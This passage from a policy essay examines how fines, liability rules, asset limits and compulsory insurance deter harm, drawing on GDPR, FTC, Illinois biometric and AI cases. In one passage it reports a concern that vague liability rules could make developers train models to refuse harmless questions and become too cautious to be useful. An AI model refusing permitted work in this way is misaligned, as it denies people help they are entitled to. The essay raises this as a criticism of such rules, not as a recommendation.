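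The first step also covers how to count violations, a question the American AI laws leave open. If a company breaks several rules through the same or linked uses of data, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the worst breach. Unrelated breaches get separate fines, each with its own maximum.

The European Data Protection Board says the figures in its fining guidelines aren't "price tags". Citing the *Dansk Rørindustri* judgment on cartel fines, it says a company need not be able to work out its fine in advance, and an authority need not reveal the exact starting amount afterwards. But the Board also lets authorities set fixed fines for particular kinds of breach, and recommends that they announce the amounts beforehand.

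### Large fines, small payments

Most of the largest fines come from Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. The list below gives the five largest GDPR fines that authorities had imposed by late 2026.

| Company and subject | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, sending Facebook data to the US (2023) | €1.2 billion | Under appeal in April 2026 |
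| Amazon, targeted advertising (2021) | €746 million | A court annulled it in March 2026 |
| TikTok, sending data to China (2025) | €530 million | The Irish High Court upheld it in June 2026 |
| Meta, children's data on Instagram (2022) | €405 million | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Google, location data (2026) | €403 million | Google challenged it in November 2026 |

Meta's €1.2 billion fine was about 1% of its turnover in the year before the decision, or roughly a quarter of the maximum. Google's fine was little more than 0.1% of the turnover of its parent company, Alphabet. Under the Board's method, a fine of that size would be a normal starting amount for a breach of low seriousness.

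The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, updated in April 2026, lists 35 fines worth €4.04 billion and the status of each. The Commission had collected 21 of them (60%), but these were worth only about €20 million, or 0.5% of the total. One €17 million fine on Meta made up most of that amount. The other collected fines were each below €1 million, and public bodies such as councils and universities paid many of them. Every fine above €17 million was still under appeal.

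Irish law explains much of this gap. The authority can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, or while an appeal is pending. A company that keeps €1.2 billion for another year and earns 5% on it makes €60 million, enough to cover large legal fees. By September 2026, Irish fines totalled about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

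The investigations are slow too. Complaints about Google's use of location data date back to 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its inquiry in February 2020 and announced a €403 million fine in September 2026. The inquiry covered only Google's conduct between May 2018 and February 2020, so the company learned the penalty more than six years after that period ended. Google then challenged the fine in court (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). If Google loses and pays in 2028, the fine will be equivalent to about €155 million paid in 2018, assuming 10% annual interest.

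The case against the dating app Tinder resembles Google's. The Data Protection Commission began examining Tinder in January 2020 and announced an €11 million fine on its operator in November 2026. The operator is challenging that fine too, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026).

No official figure covers the whole EU, so the share of the €7.1 billion in fines that companies have paid is unknown. Ireland accounts for more than half of the total, so the overall share paid can't be high. According to the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a company "must fear that the fine will in fact be imposed". A large company in Ireland can reasonably expect a fine to be imposed but not collected for many years.

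### What fined companies changed

Amazon changed its advertising practices without paying its data-protection fine. Luxembourg's regulator fined it €746 million in 2021, ordered it to comply, and set a penalty of €746,000 for each day it failed to. Amazon appealed that October and lost in the lower court in March 2025, according to PPC Land. A year later it won in the higher court. The judges found that the regulator hadn't examined whether Amazon was at least negligent. After the regulator's decision, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that companies could be fined only if they were.

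The higher court still agreed that Amazon had no valid legal basis for its targeted advertising. The Luxembourg regulator, the CNPD (2026), points out that Amazon had complied with the order by the time of the hearing. The CNPD is now working on a new decision about the fine, but RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026) reports that the regulator's president couldn't say when it would come or what it would be. The threat of the fine may have encouraged Amazon to comply, but so may the daily penalty, which would have reached €272 million in a year.

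TikTok's case shows that an order can matter more to a company than a large fine. The Irish High Court upheld the €530 million fine but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending data transfers to China. TikTok can keep sending the data in the meantime. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, calls the suspension order the part TikTok cares about commercially.

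Meta was slower to change its practices. In January 2023 the Irish authority announced fines of €390 million because Meta had relied on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising. In response, Meta switched to a different legal argument that April but kept showing the ads. In July the Court of Justice cast doubt on the new argument, and Norway's authority temporarily banned the practice in Norway, then charged Meta about €90,000 a day. Meta gave European users a choice only in November, after the ruling and the ban, when it began asking them to consent to personalised ads or pay for a subscription.

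Investors seem to notice GDPR fines. *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2023) compared the share prices of fined companies with the prices expected from general market movements. The companies lost about 1% of their value on average within three days, and the loss was much larger than the fine in almost every case.

If that loss is real and lasting, even an unpaid fine could deter. But many shares move by 1% on an ordinary day, so an average over a fairly small number of fines isn't strong evidence. A fine also often comes with an order that may reduce future revenue, and investors could be reacting to the order.

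### Separating the fines from the law

Many companies changed their behaviour when the GDPR took effect, before any authority had imposed a large fine under it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies they used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. France imposed the first large fine, €50 million on Google, eight months later.

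The drop in websites' use of suppliers had disappeared by the end of 2018. One possible reason is that websites expected strict enforcement, saw little of it, and went back to their old suppliers. The drop lasted longest for advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely. This fits the theory that companies respond to the chance of getting caught, but websites may also have cut suppliers in a hurry and then found they could use them legally.

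In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps probably misused people's data, but others may have been useful products whose makers couldn't afford to comply. The study measures the effect of the whole law, including its paperwork, so it can't show what would have happened with the same duties and smaller fines.

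Comparing strict and lenient authorities could help isolate the effect of fines. Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, but its regulator has imposed only £65 million in fines since 2018, compared with the equivalent of £6.2 billion in the EU, according to Decision Marketing. In 2023 the Irish authority fined TikTok €345 million over children's data, and the British authority fined it £12.7 million. The British regulator estimated that 1.75 million children under 13 had used TikTok in the UK in 2020, so its fine came to about £7 a child.

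TikTok dropped its appeal against the British fine in September 2026 and agreed to pay, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). Britain may therefore collect its smaller fine before Ireland collects its larger one. The size of the fines doesn't show whether TikTok treats Irish children's data more carefully than British children's, because the two decisions covered different breaches and a company that runs one service across Europe may make the same changes everywhere.

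Reports of data breaches are also a poor measure of deterrence. European authorities received an average of 443 a day, according to the latest DLA Piper survey, up 22% in a year. The rise could mean that companies lost data more often or that more of them obeyed the duty to report it.

### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order about its users' privacy. The case followed the discovery that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users. It was by far the largest privacy penalty any government had imposed. The amount was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, more than twice the GDPR's maximum percentage.

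Facebook's shares rose by 1.8% on the day newspapers reported that the FTC had approved the settlement, adding about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the penalty. The share price already reflected most of the cost, because Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. Critics took the rise as proof that the fine was too small, but it shows only that the settlement was better than investors had feared, perhaps because it left the advertising business largely alone.

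The original scandal had cost shareholders much more. In March 2018, on the first trading day after the Cambridge Analytica reports, Facebook's shares fell by about 7%, a loss of more than $35 billion. Investors were probably worried about losing users and about new regulation, as well as fines. The share price later recovered.

Facebook also had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying. He could personally face penalties for a false certification. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did nothing about the business model that had led to the violations. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of failing to comply fully with the new order as well, which Meta denied.

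The FTC could have asked for much more. The law at the time allowed up to $42,530 for each violation, so $5 billion was the maximum penalty for about 118,000 violations, and Facebook had more than 2 billion users. The two sides settled, so no court had to decide how many violations there had been.

### Set damages in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 instead lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints, face scans or similar data without first getting written consent. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that they don't have to show actual harm.

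The amount per violation is as predictable as a scheduled fine, but the number of violations was not. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), an employee sued the hamburger chain for making staff scan their fingers to use its computers. The state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. A worker who scanned a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, could claim at least $2.5 million for 2,500 scans over the five years the law allows. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to up to 9,500 workers.

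The court added that judges could award less, and suggested that the legislature look at the problem. In August 2024 Illinois changed the law so that each person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. Under that rule, 9,500 workers could claim $9.5 million for negligence or $47.5 million for recklessness. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million.

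The case supports Gabriel Weil's warning that legislatures usually make it harder to sue when they change liability law. Nobody claimed that White Castle's workers had lost $17 billion, so the case also suggests that a penalty far out of proportion to the harm may not last long.

The law had already affected products before the change. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested whom to tag in users' photos. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the settlement, the company announced that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook and delete the face data of more than a billion people. The company cited public concern and unclear regulation, and other lawsuits and investigations may have contributed. But under the $5 billion federal settlement, Facebook could have kept using face recognition if it told users clearly and got their consent.

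Other companies kept products or features out of Illinois. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises faces, and Google turns off the feature that identifies familiar visitors on its doorbell cameras. Both could have asked for consent instead, so some people in Illinois probably lost a feature they would have agreed to. These individual, publicly known decisions can't show how many ordinary employers started asking their workers for consent.

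### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data-protection authority was the first in Europe to fine OpenAI. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million penalty for training ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and for telling people too little about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered the company to run a public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period.

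A court in Rome suspended Italy's fine on OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. According to PPC Land (2026), the court ruled almost entirely on the procedural ground that Italy had no right to judge the case, and did not find OpenAI innocent. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally takes the lead. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, but it had one in Ireland by the time Italy imposed the fine.

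Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine, which did not stand. It omits the €5 million fine that Italy imposed in 2025 on Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika. Even with that fine included, there are far too few cases to show whether GDPR fines deter AI developers.

Italy's emergency order against OpenAI had more effect than its fine, which took 20 months to impose and brought in no money. At the end of March 2023, Italy temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

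The AI Act avoids the problem that defeated Italy, at least for general-purpose models, because only the Commission enforces the rules for those models, but the Act doesn't prevent long appeals.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. European authorities fined it repeatedly.

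| Authority | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines against Clearview add up to €95.7 million, and there is no public record that it has paid any of them. The company has no offices in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria in October 2025. It said the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. In Britain, a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, but a higher tribunal disagreed in 2025 and sent the case back.

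American lawsuits had more effect. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under the Illinois biometric law by agreeing to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a judge approved a second settlement, which gave the people in Clearview's database a 23% stake in the company because it couldn't afford a large cash payment. That stake was worth about $52 million, which values the company at about $225 million. The unpaid European fines therefore equaled almost half of Clearview's value.

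Clearview could ignore the European fines because it had almost nothing in Europe to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and many paying customers there, so it would be much harder for them to refuse to pay once their appeals ran out.

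## Whether an uncertain penalty deters more than a known one

The EU's courts prefer cartel fines that companies can't easily foresee, because a company could otherwise weigh the fine against its profit. Research only partly supports this view. A company that doesn't know what the rule requires may take too much care or too little. If it knows the rule but not the size of the fine, it may become more cautious, though the evidence for this comes from small experiments.

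### When the rule is unclear

The main theory of unclear rules began with an article for lawyers, Craswell and Calfee's *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984). Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) then formally modeled a company that cares only about its average result.

In the model, an unclear rule has two opposing effects on how much care the company takes. The company may escape liability even if it is careless, so it expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes, which encourages too little care. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance that a court will make it pay anything, which encourages too much care.

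Suppose each week of testing costs a developer $10 million. The third week reduces the expected harm from its model by $20 million, the fourth by $12 million, the fifth by $6 million and the sixth by $3 million. Four weeks of testing is best for society, because the fifth week costs more than it saves. If the law clearly required four weeks and made any developer that fell short pay for all the harm, the developer would test for exactly four weeks.

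Now suppose the law requires only "adequate" testing, and the developer thinks a court is equally likely to demand two, three, four, five or six weeks. The table compares two models that differ only in how much harm remains after testing. Expected cost is the cost of testing plus expected damages. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Weeks of testing | Chance of liability | Remaining harm, dangerous model | Expected cost, dangerous model | Remaining harm, safer model | Expected cost, safer model |
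|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 132 | 125.6 | 42 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 112 | 97.2 | 22 | **43.2** |
| 4 | 40% | 100 | 80 | 10 | 44 |
| 5 | 20% | 94 | 68.8 | 4 | 50.8 |
| 6 | 0% | 91 | **60** | 1 | 60 |

The developer tests the dangerous model for six weeks, two more than it should, because even a 20% chance of paying $94 million costs more than another week of testing. It tests the safer model for only three weeks. The court is as likely to require too much testing as too little, but Calfee and Craswell showed that such errors don't cancel out.

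If the court's decision were no better than a coin toss, extra testing wouldn't lower the chance of liability, and the developer would expect to pay for half the harm. A fourth week of testing would then reduce its expected payments by $6 million but cost $10 million. The developer would stop testing after two or three weeks, however dangerous the model was.

These results complicate the usual advice to set damages at the harm divided by the chance of paying. With a 40% chance of liability, that advice would multiply damages by 2.5, even though the developer already tests the dangerous model too much. If a court made the developer pay only 40% of the harm, it would test for exactly four weeks. Calfee and Craswell also considered charging a company only for the extra harm it causes by falling short of the standard. That removes the reason to take too much care, but the company then takes too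 little.

A flat fine works particularly badly with an unclear rule. In the same example, any fine above $60 million makes the developer test for six weeks, and any smaller fine makes it skip testing. With a clear four-week rule, any fine above $40 million would make it test for four weeks. Craswell (1999) found in *Deterrence and Damages* that the best flat fine can be higher or lower than the harm divided by the average chance of punishment, so an authority starting from that figure can't be sure whether to raise or lower it.

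### When an authority may punish harmless conduct

A vague rule also leads authorities to punish companies that have done no harm. In *Legal Uncertainty, Competition Law Enforcement Procedures and Optimal Penalties*, Katsoulacos and Ulph (2014) found that how large fines should be when a competition authority makes such mistakes depends on what the companies know about their own conduct.

Suppose 30% of model releases are harmful and the authority investigates half of all releases. Of the releases it investigates, it condemns 80% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 30% of the harmless ones. The releases it condemns still do more harm than good overall. The table shows the best fine under these invented figures, counting only a release's effects on people other than the developer.

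| What developers know | Best fine, as a multiple of the gain | Releases the fine prevents |
|---|---|---|
| How the authority would rule on their own release | 2 | 80% of harmful ones and 30% of harmless ones |
| Whether their release is harmful, but not how the authority would rule | 2.5 | All harmful ones and no harmless ones |
| Neither, and releases do more harm than good on average | 4.4 | All of them |
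| Neither, and releases do more good than harm on average | 0 | None |

In the second row, a developer with a harmful release has a 40% chance of being fined, so a fine of 2.5 times its gain removes its expected profit. A developer with a harmless release has only a 15% chance of being fined, so it goes ahead. The uncertainty helps deter harmful releases here, because a developer that knew the authority would mistakenly clear its harmful model would release it.

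The last row shows the zero-fine result that Bageri and colleagues considered irrelevant to cartels. It holds only if companies can't tell whether their own conduct is harmful and this kind of conduct is beneficial on average. Katsoulacos and Ulph found that if either condition fails, uncertainty about the authority's decision calls for a higher fine, because companies see a smaller chance of paying it.

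A developer that hides a bad test result knows what it is doing, so it belongs in the second row. One that releases a model whose abilities nobody understands is closer to the last two rows, and people disagree about which applies. The zero-fine result is therefore a reason against heavy fines for honest misjudgements about new risks, but it does not support low fines for lying.

Mistaken fines may also weaken deterrence more than the earlier formula implies. That formula gives the same weight to fining an innocent company and clearing a guilty one. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) argue that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more, because people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and because a rule guides them less if they can be punished for obeying it.

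### When the amount is unclear

An unpredictable fine deters a risk-averse company more than a fixed fine with the same average, because the company would rather pay the fixed one. Unpredictability doesn't add any deterrence for a company that cares only about the average fine.

People may also dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, illustrated it in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are yellow, and the other 60 are blue or red in unknown proportions. If drawing the right colour wins $100, most people would rather bet on yellow than on blue. But they would also rather bet on "blue or red" than on "yellow or red". Both times, they choose the bet whose odds they know. These choices contradict each other, because the first implies that yellow is likelier than blue and the second implies the reverse.

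Someone who dislikes unknown odds might obey a rule to avoid gambling on an unknown penalty. But people also tend to take risks to avoid losses. Given a choice between a certain loss and a 25% chance of losing four times as much, most people take the gamble. For this reason, one member of the Baker, Harel and Kugler team expected people to prefer uncertain penalties (*The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, 2004).

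In one experiment, the less participants knew about a fine or the chance of getting caught, the less often they generally took the action that risked it. The action could earn them real money, and the fine was also real. Some participants knew the exact fine, some knew it would be one of two equally likely amounts, and some knew the two amounts but not the odds. Similarly, the researchers told participants that the chance of getting caught was 30%, that it was equally likely to be 20% or 40%, or that it was either 20% or 40%, without giving the odds.

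The result for the chance of getting caught is more surprising than the result for the fine, because under the standard theory even a risk-averse person should treat an even chance of a 20% or 40% risk the same as a 30% risk. But when participants didn't know the odds, some may have assumed the worse figure, which would make the expected penalty higher as well as less certain. Baker and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

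Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, later asked 125 people whether they would speed on a series of imaginary car trips. Obeying the limit earned 60 cents a trip. Speeding earned a dollar, minus a fine for those who got caught. On each of the first ten trips, participants were equally likely to face a one-third chance of a 90-cent fine or a two-thirds chance of a 45-cent fine. Under either system, the average fine for speeding was 30 cents. On later trips, participants voted on which system to use and learned the result before deciding whether to speed.

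Participants sped on about 60% of trips when they didn't know which penalty system applied, and significantly more often when they did. But the uncertain trips always came first, and participants were also more likely to speed when the system they had voted for won, so experience and voting may explain part of the difference. A higher average fine also reduced speeding.

Other results are mixed. *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, an experiment on lying, found that telling people only the minimum fine deterred them more than telling them the full range of fines and the odds of each. That may be because people who know only the minimum imagine a much larger fine. The AI laws mostly publish a maximum fine and no minimum. Salmon and Shniderman (2019) used ambiguous punishments in an experiment on paying tax and found only limited evidence that people were risk-averse.

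Outside the laboratory, discretion often makes fines smaller as well as less predictable. American highway patrol officers, for example, can depart from the official speeding fine. Researchers estimate that this makes roads less safe, partly because the motorists whom officers spare would have responded especially strongly to full fines.

### From volunteers to company boards

In the speeding experiment, speeding paid only 10 cents more than obeying on average, so a slight dislike of risk was enough to change someone's mind. The developer in the earlier example gains $1 billion by skipping a test and faces an expected fine of at most $300 million under the EU's 3% cap. Its board would run the test only if it treated that expected fine as more than three times its real size.

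The cap also limits how far an authority can use uncertainty to deter. If varying the fines halved their average, they would deter as well as a fixed $600 million fine only if each expected dollar worried the board twice as much. Uncapped damages don't have this problem. Baker and colleagues warn that making punitive damages more predictable could weaken deterrence even if the average award stayed the same, which counts against a fixed formula for punitive damages in AI cases.

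There are other reasons to expect boards to react less than volunteers. Shareholders who own small stakes in many companies can ignore much of the risk in any one of them. A company's lawyers can study past fines and narrow the likely range, which the volunteers couldn't do. Where insurance is legal, an insurer can take over an uncertain liability for a fixed premium. The developer then faces a known price, unless the insurer excludes the risk or raises the premium sharply because it can't estimate the odds.

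Managers may still be more cautious than shareholders, because a very large fine could cost them their jobs. But a board that expects a rival to launch first may see delay as a certain loss and risk the fine to avoid it, like the people who would rather risk losing four times as much than accept a certain loss.

None of these experiments tested company directors. *Ambiguity and enforcement*, a study of police patrols, cites the closest comparison, a finding that criminals take more risks than students or entrepreneurs. This makes it a little less worrying to use students as stand-ins for business people, but company directors can rely on legal departments and insurers, which an entrepreneur choosing between small gambles does not have.

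Companies' behaviour outside the laboratory shows more clearly that they dislike vague rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer standards and will even accept less favourable rules to get them. The paper's explanation does not assume that companies are risk-averse. Under a vague rule, a company gains nothing extra if its conduct turns out to be well within the law, but it faces a larger sanction or a greater chance of prosecution if its conduct turns out to be far outside it, so it loses on average from the vagueness.

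But a company can dislike a vague rule without becoming safer because of it. In the testing example, the vague rule raised the developer's cost from $40 million to $60 million for the dangerous model and to $43.2 million for the safer one, and the developer still tested the safer one too little.

### Clear duties and vague ones

The EU courts developed their view of unpredictable fines in cartel cases, where companies know that fixing prices is illegal. Some duties in the AI laws are equally clear. A developer in New York knows that it has 72 hours to report a serious incident. If it doesn't know whether a late report would cost $100,000 or $1 million, it can avoid the risk only by reporting on time. Uncertainty about the amount can't make it overcautious, though a maximum of $1 million may still be too low to deter it.

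Other duties are much vaguer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but nobody has settled how much reduction is enough. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which contradict each other. If a developer can't tell which definition a court will use, extra work on fairness may barely lower its chance of liability, much as in the coin-toss case.

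When extra effort lowers the chance of liability, a large, unpredictable fine can misdirect that effort. A developer may write more documents for a future judge, repeat familiar tests, or make its model refuse harmless questions, while neglecting a danger that no court has yet considered. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that unclear liability rules could make models too cautious to be useful for teaching or research.

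An authority can make a duty clearer without treating every company alike. Katsoulacos and Ulph (2010), in *The Welfare Effects of Legal Uncertainty and its Implications for Enforcement Procedures*, give the example of an authority that bans a practice only for firms above a certain market share. If the authority explains how it measures market share, each firm can work out in advance whether the ban applies to it. The AI Office could similarly announce which test results would lead it to restrict a model, and still decide the size of any fine case by case. Developers might then design their models to pass those tests, so the office would have to update the tests often.

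An authority that wants to keep companies uncertain can do so more fairly by randomizing inspections than by randomizing fines. In 1982 a New York judge flipped a coin to decide whether to jail someone for 20 days or 30. The public was outraged, and the judge was censured. Baker and colleagues think people object much less when chance decides whom the police investigate. If the average number of inspections stays the same, random ones may not deter a company that cares only about averages any more than regular ones would. But they stop a developer from learning the date in advance and preparing for it.

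## Losses larger than the developer can pay

A court can order an AI developer to pay $500 billion in damages, but the victims can't collect more than the company has. The company's assets therefore limit what it pays, even when the law sets no cap. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this limit weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm treats it as a $30,000 loss, and so has too little reason to prevent it.

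### A precaution that doesn't pay

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and runs a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. Assume that courts would be certain to hold the developer liable. The precaution reduces the expected harm by 0.9% of $500 billion, or $4.5 billion a year, so for society it is well worth the cost. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so the precaution saves it just $450 million a year in expected damages, and the developer doesn't take it.

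| What the developer can lose | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does it spend the $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $45 million | No |
| $50 billion | $450 million | No |
| $300 billion | $2.7 billion | Yes |
| $500 billion | $4.5 billion | Yes |

Uncapped liability gives a developer a financial reason to take this precaution only if the developer is worth more than about $111 billion. A developer worth $50 billion also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion would save it nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

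The developer also has too little reason to keep the model off the market. If running it without the precaution brings in $2 billion of profit a year, the developer will run it, because it expects to pay only $500 million a year in damages even though the expected harm is $5 billion.

Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only reduces its chance of having to pay. If the precaution only halved the chance of disaster, to 0.5%, it would still save society $2.5 billion a year. Only a developer with more than $200 billion to lose would take it under strict liability, but $100 billion would be enough under negligence, because the precaution would remove the developer's whole 1% risk of losing everything. This counts somewhat against Weil's preference for strict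 liability, but only if a court can tell which precautions a careful developer would have taken.

### Shrinking what victims can seize

Shareholders normally lose only what they have invested, so victims can't recover the rest from them. A company can further limit what it can lose by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary. If a group worth $400 billion ran the model through a subsidiary with $5 billion, the precaution would be worth only $45 million a year to the group. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay for its subsidiary's accidents. Shavell thinks making the parent liable reduces risk if the parent has its own assets and can control the subsidiary.

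Debt can have the same effect. Suppose the $50 billion developer borrows $40 billion against its data centres and pays the money to its shareholders. Secured lenders get paid before accident victims, so the victims can collect only $10 billion. The precaution is then worth $90 million a year to the owners. Legislators could put victims ahead of lenders, which would give lenders a reason to check a developer's safety. But lenders would also charge more interest, leaving the owners with less to lose in a disaster and less reason to prevent one.

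### Whether frontier developers could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they would easily survive. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they had little cash to spare but might have been able to raise more from investors.

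These mid-2025 figures are out of date, since OpenAI alone expected its revenue to more than triple that year. Trout concluded that a lack of assets isn't the industry's main problem. The race for market share, overconfident founders and the temptation to leave safety research to others probably matter more. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

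Trout also points out that the standard model counts only current assets and ignores future profits. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 mostly for its expected future profits, and its owners would lose that value in a bankruptcy. If the model counted that value, OpenAI would take the precaution in the example. Liability may therefore deter a highly valued company even if its victims could never recover much.

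But a disaster could cause losses far larger than the $20 billion that insurers can cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. If an AI model helped someone cause a similar pandemic, no developer could cover the losses. The limit set by a developer's assets therefore seems to be a serious problem for the disasters that worry people most, though a minor one for ordinary lawsuits against the largest companies.

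### Compulsory insurance

A developer that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it. In the example, 90% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the developer would never bear. Shavell therefore considered making insurance compulsory. If the insurer could see how careful the developer was, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. Spending $1 billion on the precaution would then save the developer $4.5 billion in premiums, the same amount it saves society.

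Compulsory insurance would weaken deterrence if the insurer couldn't tell whether the developer was careful. The premium would be the same either way and the insurer would pay for everything, so the developer would have no financial reason to take care. One remedy, which Weil prefers, is insurance that starts paying only after a disaster has used up the developer's own assets. The developer would still have $50 billion to lose.

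Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

However, nobody sells $500 billion of cover. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, and they also need it for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Suppose the developer bought $20 billion of perfectly priced cover on top of its own $50 billion. The precaution would then save the developer 0.9% of $70 billion, or $630 million, which is still less than the precaution costs.

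Trout proposes requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against catastrophes. Unlike ordinary policies, this insurance couldn't exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers also couldn't buy it from a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to question the parent's judgement.

Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which a large developer could afford. But insurers probably wouldn't offer more than about $500 million of cover. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government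 could force existing insurers to share the risk.

A policy of this size would influence the developer mostly through its conditions, because the precaution would lower a fair premium for $2 billion of cover by only $18 million a year. The insurer could refuse to cover a developer that didn't take the precaution, much as cyber insurers require customers to use extra login checks. But the insurer can lose only $2 billion, so it has no more reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $2 billion one.

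### What insurers exclude

For now, many insurers are trying to limit their coverage of AI risks. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies by using standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for American insurers. Several insurers have also filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues.

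Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using what insurers say publicly. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applied to 39 of the threats. Other insurers now sell AI policies that cover problems such as invented answers and leaked data. The largest standalone policies pay up to $50 million, or 0.01% of the loss in the example.

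Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers the combined losses if one widely used model fails and harms customers of many insurers at once. Insurance normally works because only a few customers have an accident in any year, and the other customers' premiums pay for those losses. Three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so a fault in one model could lead thousands of customers to file claims at the same time.

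These exclusions make compulsory insurance risky for the industry as well. If the law required cover that nobody sold, developers would have to stop operating. Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover. Bank loans required that cover, so construction projects halted and airlines grounded planes until the government intervened.

### The nuclear bargain

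American nuclear law deals with the same problem by limiting operators' liability and requiring them to insure against it. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as Trout and colleagues describe it, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses above that. Because liability was limited, insurers were willing to enter the market and electricity companies were willing to build reactors.

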